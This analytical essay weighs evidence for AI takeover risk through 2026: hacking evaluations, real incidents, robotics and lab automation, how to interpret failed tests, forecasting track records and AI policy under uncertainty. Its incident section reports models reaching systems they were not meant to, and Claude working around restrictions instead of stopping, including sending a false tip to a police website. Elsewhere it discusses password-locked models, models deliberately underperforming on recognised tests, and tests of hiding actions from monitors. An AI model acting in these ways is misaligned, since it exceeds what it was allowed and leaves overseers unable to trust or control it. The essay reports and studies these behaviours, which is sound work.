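Hacking is the best-supported step in takeover stories. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe.

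Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding flaws in programs and turning them into working attacks. It found a real jump in the ability to build attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It couldn't tell how much the ability to find flaws had improved, because organisations using Mythos had reported many more flaws but had also spent much more money looking. Genewein and colleagues report that later in the year OpenAI used AI to find and confirm nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give users privileges they shouldn't have, and to draft fixes for them. That many confirmed flaws would be hard to explain unless AI had become good at finding them, though a large budget would still help.

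Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos could carry out an attack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated attacks with many steps. One simulation had 32 steps and ended with control of a company's whole network. The year before, Dubber and Lazar had found no reliable AI tool for the last stage of an attack, when the system must decide what to do inside the network. Mythos partly filled that gap, although the testers had set its goal.

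No security team was watching the simulated company's network or responding to alerts, and Mythos wasn't penalized for triggering them. These limitations come from the institute's own list, quoted in a Hacker News thread posted by dgavey, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute therefore couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. But many real networks are poorly defended, and an attacker can choose which one to try.

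### Models in places they were not meant to reach

Several incidents in 2026 took place on real systems. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to OpenAI's report on a breach of its research infrastructure on 19 July, during a set of evaluations called ExploitGym. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

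Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect this and tell the police, who had already marked the tip as spam.

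These incidents resemble the early part of a takeover story, where a system gets past a barrier that its makers thought would hold. They also show that this can happen without anyone building a malicious AI or asking for an escape. In the police case, nobody at the company noticed for two months, and all ten routes to takeover in the earlier calculation depended on going unnoticed for months. But a single message can go unnoticed much more easily than a long operation. The published accounts don't describe a model that built up money or followers, copied itself somewhere its makers couldn't reach, or fought off attempts to shut it down. Nor did any of these models need to make anything physical.

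The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think even the resemblance is misleading. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), written in September, before the October disclosures, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the hacking incidents that summer resulted from poor security, and that talk of runaway models lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. They are right that someone left a security gap and that the companies are answerable for it. But a gap matters more when a model can find it, and a weaker model would probably not have got out. Takeover stories also assume that people will make security mistakes. The incidents support that assumption, though they are little evidence of what a model would do after getting out.

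### Robots and laboratories

There is much less evidence of what AI systems can do in the physical world. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a robot with that success rate is useful if someone is there to deal with its failures. If a job had 20 steps that all had to succeed, and the robot had an independent 96% chance at each, it would have a 44% chance of finishing the job.

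A general-purpose language model can also control a robot, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That rate isn't comparable to the factory figure, because the factory robot did a narrow job in a real setting, while the models did varied jobs in a simulation. Simulations leave out worn joints, slippery parts and anything else their makers didn't think to include.

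Laboratories run by AI matter more for scenarios about new technology, since waiting for people to carry out experiments would slow an AI down. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and interpreting the results. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none of them was new. The robots did mix and heat the powders, but the claim that they had discovered new materials depended on the system's own analysis of its results.

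In a more recent project, which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, the model GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the project cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The AI worked through the cycle of design and testing with thousands of tests in each round, as those who expect fast progress recommend. But it was improving a process that already worked and gave quick, measurable results. Nobody knows how many rounds it would take to get a first result from a machine unlike any that exists.

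An AI might also get physical work done by instructing people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no teaching except on safety. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

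Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models tended to get further through the procedures and did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without, though a difference of that size could be chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

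The models had knowledge that people had trouble getting out of them, and in the laboratory people also had to do the physical work. Four in ten of the laboratory participants who had models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In a separate study done on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology questions and exercises, but the models often scored higher still when they worked without the novices.

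### What a failed test shows

A success shows that a system can do at least that much under the conditions of the test, including any help it had. Claude's police tip shows that some version of Claude could submit a web form without permission, and later failures wouldn't change that. But we can't infer from one success how often the system would succeed again, or whether it would succeed against someone trying to stop it.

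A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the fault may lie in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a system can do. METR tries different tools and settings on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the real ones, and checks whether a model failed because it ran out of its allowance of text. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) describes language models trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers knew that an ability was there but ordinary questions wouldn't reveal it. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. This is encouraging for testers when somebody can supply good examples, but nobody has any for a feat that no human can perform.

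How much a failed test should change our minds depends on how likely it was to catch the ability. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability, and let d be the probability that the test would reveal it if so. Assuming the test never credits a system with an ability it lacks, the probability after a failure is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has an ability, and a test doesn't reveal it. If the test had a 60% chance of revealing the ability in a system that has it, their estimate should fall to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If the test had only a 10% chance, their estimate should fall to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47%.

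| Chance that the test would reveal the ability | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

Sceptics and proponents can therefore see the same failed test, reason correctly and still disagree. A failed test should bring someone who starts at 90% down to even odds only if the test was very thorough. If nobody has run a test, which is often the case, or a company has run one and kept the result private, d is zero and the probability doesn't change. METR warns that its published measurements aren't a complete record of the most capable models.

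The laboratory trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Someone who had thought such an effect and no effect equally likely, and who allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, should lower their probability of the effect from 50% to about 40%. The result is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models gave novices a very large advantage, but only a weak reason to doubt a moderate one.

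Testers are more likely to find an ability the model has if they make more attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would reveal the ability 65% of the time. If all ten failed, someone who had thought it 50% likely that the model had the ability should lower that to 26%. But if all ten used the same bad prompt, they might provide little more evidence than one attempt. A model that had learnt to recognise tests could also do badly on purpose, and repeating the test wouldn't help.

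Even a good test of one model soon loses its value as evidence about the next. The person who went from 50% to 29% after a failure might think that, if this model lacks the ability, one released a year later has a 30% chance of having gained it. Their probability for the later model should then be 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.3, or about 50% again. The people in the laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, and testing the models of December 2026 in the same way would take another eight weeks in the laboratory. If time horizons on METR's software tasks have grown about tenfold a year since the trial's models were released, the trial may already be a poor guide to what a novice could do with the newer ones, although better software skills needn't mean better laboratory advice.

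## Whose predictions about undemonstrated abilities have come true?

Tests of current models go out of date quickly, so anyone planning ahead has to predict abilities that no system has yet shown. Proponents extrapolate from general progress and expect AI to keep gaining new abilities. Sceptics would rather wait for proof, and asking for proof isn't a forecast that can be wrong. But people who wait still have to plan, and they usually plan for AI that can do roughly what it does now. We can check how accurate that implicit forecast has been.

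### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, as well as "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds.

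By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
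| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, just enough for gold. The experts had thought this nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but both groups had considered it very unlikely.

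If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all of them happening, and the experts' figures about 500 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

The gold medal also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. By then, forecasters who had kept up with the news were no longer surprised. Some months before the contest, the median answer to the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) on the forecasting site Metaculus was December 2025.

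The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, which is roughly how people plan when they wait for proof, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This modestly supports extrapolation, but the comparison covered all 38 questions, not just those about AI, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which both rules tend to predict well.

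The participants also overestimated progress in some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He tried to write it forwards, asking each year what would plausibly come next, and remarked that most stories about the future are written backwards from a chosen ending. He reviewed the results with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The table shows the main predictions.

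| Year | What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–25 | Text predictors become chatbots, then write "notes to self" to reason, then work as agents | Right, at about the right times |
| 2023 | AI revenue is high enough to cover training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The US restricts chip exports to China | It did so in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
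| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right |
| 2024 | Companies don't train substantially bigger models | Disputed |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda surges | It grew less than he feared |
| By 2026 | The internet splits into separate systems for different ideologies | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI masters the negotiation game Diplomacy, and training on games produces useful agents | An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, and companies trained agents on other tasks |
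| 2025 | Researchers test whether AIs will betray people, then argue about the results | Right |
| 2025 | A popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier recalls one |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots | Right about assistants, too low on users |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | Wrong, partly because processing the images costs too much |

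An independent evaluation, *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The printed totals for the last two categories are each one lower.) The share graded right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. That is still an impressive record for a story written before ChatGPT, especially as Kokotajlo didn't expect every detail to come true.

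The grading was rough, though, since it took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The evaluator changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some predictions would be hard to grade even with more time. The evaluator listed the prediction that models wouldn't get substantially bigger in 2024 among the most impressive successes, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The evaluator also thought Kokotajlo was wrong to say that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, but a reader thought he was completely right.

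*AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

### Failed forecasts on both sides

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Nine years later, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a site that scores prominent predictions, counts this as a miss. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images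 and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients and advise other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

Driverless cars also took longer than many people expected. Elon University's timeline of forecasts from the early 2000s lists "autopilot vehicles" under 2015. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use a self-driving car within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year. Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025, with an employee in each car.

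Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gave few firm dates. It predicted that medical progress would probably extend the life of someone then aged 30 into the 2040s or 2050s, when "medical advances may permit actual rejuvenation". That person is now 70, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but nobody has built the cell-repair machines Drexler had in mind. In 1995 he made a more definite forecast of complete molecular assemblers and uploaded human minds by 2026, and he was wrong about both. *Engines of Creation* also predicted a worldwide system of linked documents within about a decade, and the Web opened to the public in 1991.

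Sceptics have made equally bad predictions. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He opened with Hinton's remark about radiologists and argued that bigger networks wouldn't fix deep learning's problems with reasoning and reliability. Three years later, systems based on deep learning won Olympiad gold, and such systems have since proved famous conjectures. Marcus can fairly reply that models still make strange mistakes, and that the best mathematical results rely on conventional proof-checking software, which fits his call for hybrid systems. But anyone who took his title as a forecast would have been badly misled. He was right that radiologists still had jobs, but this was poor evidence about what the technology could soon do.

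AI researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Less than two years later, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium problems. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had published a fairly bullish article about AI that March, but he had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

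Some sceptics misjudged the business too. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026) quotes Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, calling Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% the following year.

### Is the physical world harder to predict?

Many of these cases suggest that forecasts about software come true early, while those about machines or institutions come true late. Kokotajlo was right about agents but wrong about chip factories, as Drexler was right about linked documents but wrong about assemblers. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up while his political and cultural ones mostly didn't, and sees a similar pattern in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the laboratories still compete with each other. Older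 predictions show something similar. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, looked at forecasts made between 1903 and 1970 and found that most made after 1950 failed, except those about communications.

However, Wang also found that most predictions from before 1950 came true, and many of those involved physical technology. More recently, solar power grew for years at a much faster rate than the International Energy Agency forecast, even though people had to manufacture the panels, install them and connect them to a grid.

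Forecasts about digital abilities can also be too early. AI Forecast Ledger records as misses Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's claim that it would be writing 90% of code by then. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75% by the end of that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many subjects. The best score was 37.2%. Todd thinks company leaders' predictions have worked fairly well if one assumes that what they expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

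Predictions of how quickly people would adopt AI or pay for it have erred in both directions. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to some extent, overestimated economic indicators. But the blog Planned Obsolescence reports that its author's predictions about 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

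When Collier suggested that enthusiasts underestimate how long physical work takes, Kokotajlo called this a myth. He had been too optimistic about chip factories, but he had also predicted that there would be no self-driving cars and underestimated the number of chatbot users. Collier replied that she was asking about physical things, not about how many people used AI. They disagreed partly about which cases counted as physical. Driverless cars are physical, but the main difficulty was writing software that could handle rare situations on the road. Someone who already knows that a forecast failed can easily classify it as physical and count it as support for Collier's claim.

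A better explanation for most of these cases is whether the forecaster had a measured trend in the thing being predicted. Forecasters had one for benchmark scores and for the cost of solar panels. Hinton could extrapolate software's accuracy on scans, but not the number of radiologists hospitals would employ. Kokotajlo could extrapolate the size of training runs, but had much less data to extrapolate from when he predicted that the internet would divide along ideological lines. This pattern was also noticed after the fact, so it needs testing on new forecasts.

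### How forecasts get into the record

People remember Hinton's remark because it was wrong and Kokotajlo's essay because it was largely right. Suppose 200 people wrote scenarios in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. The probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Kokotajlo got so many specific details right that luck is an unlikely explanation, but one extrapolator's success doesn't show that extrapolators usually do well.

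To reduce this problem, Luu started *Futurist predictions* from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of choosing which ones to check. That prevents the evaluator from picking favourites, though some of the futurists may be well known because of a striking success. A tournament is better, because the organisers choose the people and questions before anyone knows the answers.

Vague wording also makes records unreliable. AI Forecast Ledger scores Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. But Altman wrote only that we "may" see the first agents do so, and programmers were already using coding agents that year. By September 2026, the site had settled five of its 11 forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions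 as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

The order in which forecasts resolve favours the extrapolators. A prediction that an advance will take until 2054 fails as soon as the advance happens, while a prediction that it will happen by 2030 can't fail until 2030. Anyone reviewing long-range forecasts in 2026 will therefore find more that were too slow than too fast, even if both mistakes are equally common. This effect can't explain the errors in short-range forecasts, such as the one about the Olympiad. And some groups haven't been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones, and judged them about right on the whole.

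Hardly any of these predictions concern abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The record is also biased against forecasts of human extinction, because people can count the ones that fail but nobody would be alive to count one that came true.

### From benchmarks to power

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world, but accepts that the record on capabilities favours people who expect it to. He seems right about the record. On checkable tasks that an AI can do at a computer, assuming that AI would not gain abilities it had yet to demonstrate has been a bad way to predict the next few years.

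The tournament provides little evidence about what those abilities would let an AI do to the world. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risks, so that accuracy doesn't help much in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. Superforecasters predicted progress on AI benchmarks less accurately than the experts did, but were about as accurate overall.

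Kokotajlo's record has similar limits. He told Collier that the additional trust it earns him should be "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *What 2026 looks like* covered how text predictors would develop into agents. Kokotajlo thinks *AI 2027* may be harder to get right because it also requires AI to automate its own development and start an intelligence explosion. Nardo adds that politics will increasingly affect what happens, and that nobody can predict governments' responses by extending a line on a graph.

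Suppose two people each think there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some very high level of general ability by 2035. One thinks such an AI would have a 90% chance of being able to overpower humanity, and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates of the chance that AI will be able to overpower humanity by this route are therefore 18% and 2%. If several years of accurate benchmark forecasts convince both that the chance of reaching that level is really 60%, their estimates should rise to 54% and 6%. Both estimates have tripled, but one is still nine times the other, because the benchmarks didn't test whether such an AI could overpower humanity.

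## How much evidence should be required before acting on an undemonstrated capability?

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, so each reaction could heat the surrounding air and cause more reactions, until the reactions had spread around the world. Nobody could test this safely, so the scientists building the bomb had to rely on calculation.

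Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated before the test that the risk was very low. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument more fully in a classified report in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that it compares the energy fusion would release with the energy the air would lose. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The report defines

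safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy release.

The fire can spread only if the safety factor is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction. Even under these worst-case assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, where energy losses are far greater than the gains.

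A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin by itself, but there was also a much larger one. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to the dangerous temperature. By the report's figures, this would take the energy from completely fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, most of which didn't fission.

The calculation could settle the question because it needed only an upper limit on how likely fusion was and a good estimate of the energy losses. Both came from physics that people had tested in other settings. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge measured the reactions with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

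Such a calculation can still leave something out. Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 report didn't cover how neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. That omission didn't affect the conclusion about fire. But the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel, and in 1954 it exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted.

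The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) finds no basis in the 1946 report for calculating such a probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

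Maciej Ceglowski opened his Idle Words talk on superintelligence with this episode. He said the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. This implies a contrast with intelligence, which has no such laws. Nobody can write down how fast an AI would gain power and how fast human defences would take it away, and then prove that one rate always exceeds the other.

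This is an equally good objection to anyone who is certain that superintelligence would overpower us and to anyone who is certain that it wouldn't. The physicists dismissed the danger because they could show that the heat would escape, not because nobody had ever seen the air catch fire. There are equally strong arguments that a few particular feats, such as guessing a 256-bit key, are infeasible, but there is no such argument against AI takeover in general.

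### Who has to prove what?

Governments have to make decisions about AI without a calculation of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". According to its second edition (February 2026), AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks builds up slowly, so governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Contributors to the first edition included Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have each argued for a different response to the dilemma.

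Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction by AI. The second is to combine theory with observation, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

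Narayanan and Kapoor also show why we couldn't use a good track record to decide whose estimate to trust. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1% floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, and each of those by less than a percentage point. Detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, ten thousand times too high, without anyone noticing.

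Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates of the risk. They do want governments to act, but through policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they say is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

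A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader is right, but the political argument doesn't depend on the claim that restrictions would increase the risk. Refusing to use a probability doesn't avoid judging the risk, because a government that decides against a precaution has in effect judged the risk too low to justify it.

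In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 colleagues argue that the standard of proof should depend on the policy, and that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. They call for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and for a plan that matches policies to circumstances. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that these goals are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. A later version of the proposal, published in *Science* in 2025, puts more weight on policies that produce evidence.

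Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with how evidence gets produced. Companies hold much of the information about AI risks and have reasons not to record it, since a lawyer could use an engineer's worried email against them in court. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. If governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, the evidence may never appear.

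Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning certain uses. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, commission independent risk assessments and report serious incidents. Uncertainty about a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which costs less and helps people learn more about the risk.

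California has roughly followed this distinction. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and said that AI rules must be based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed a law that mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

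Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can demand evidence to cause delay, but the demand may still be reasonable in the case of AI. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and there is no comparable evidence for AI takeover.

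Williams calls his doubts about imminent superintelligence "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy, but he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

Williams sees two limits to this position. First, he knows of no decisive argument for it, so sceptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this possibility should strongly influence collective decisions. Second, even the best sceptical arguments show only that progress will be slower and its results less extreme than enthusiasts expect. Slower progress would leave more time to collect evidence, but people would still have to do so.

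### Waiting for a demonstration

An AI could fully demonstrate that it can overpower humanity only by doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

Even a detailed argument is hard to supply. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, they could say which material would split and why that might cause an explosion. Nielsen gives three reasons why people worried about superintelligence can't easily do the same:

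- If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail today, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence.
- A sufficiently convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe.
- People who think of a workable route are reluctant to publish it, since someone might use it.

The first reason is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a route that is easy to describe might still take superhuman skill to follow. All three reasons would also make evidence scarce if the danger weren't real, so although they can explain why proof is missing, they can't substitute for it.

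Testers can study the parts of a catastrophe without causing one. The Oak Ridge researchers measured how readily nuclei fuse without putting the atmosphere at risk. Similarly, testers can see whether an AI can take over a simulated network, copy itself to another machine in a sealed laboratory, or hide its actions from a monitor. Success is evidence about one part of a takeover, though failure may show little if the test was poor.

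Near misses can also provide evidence. Casper and colleagues warn against trusting a good safety record, noting that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke up in 1986. But earlier shuttle flights had damaged the type of seal that later failed on Challenger, and engineers had objected to the launch. The record looked good only to people who counted disasters and ignored the damage. This is a strong argument for making AI companies report incidents even when they cause no harm.

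### Pascal's mugging

If people should sometimes act without a demonstration, someone could try to use any imagined disaster to demand action. Yudkowsky described the best-known version of this worry in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if p is the probability that the threat is real and N is the number of people at risk, the expected number of deaths if you refuse is p × N, and the stranger can always name a larger N. Unless p shrinks at least as fast as N grows, it seems you have to pay.

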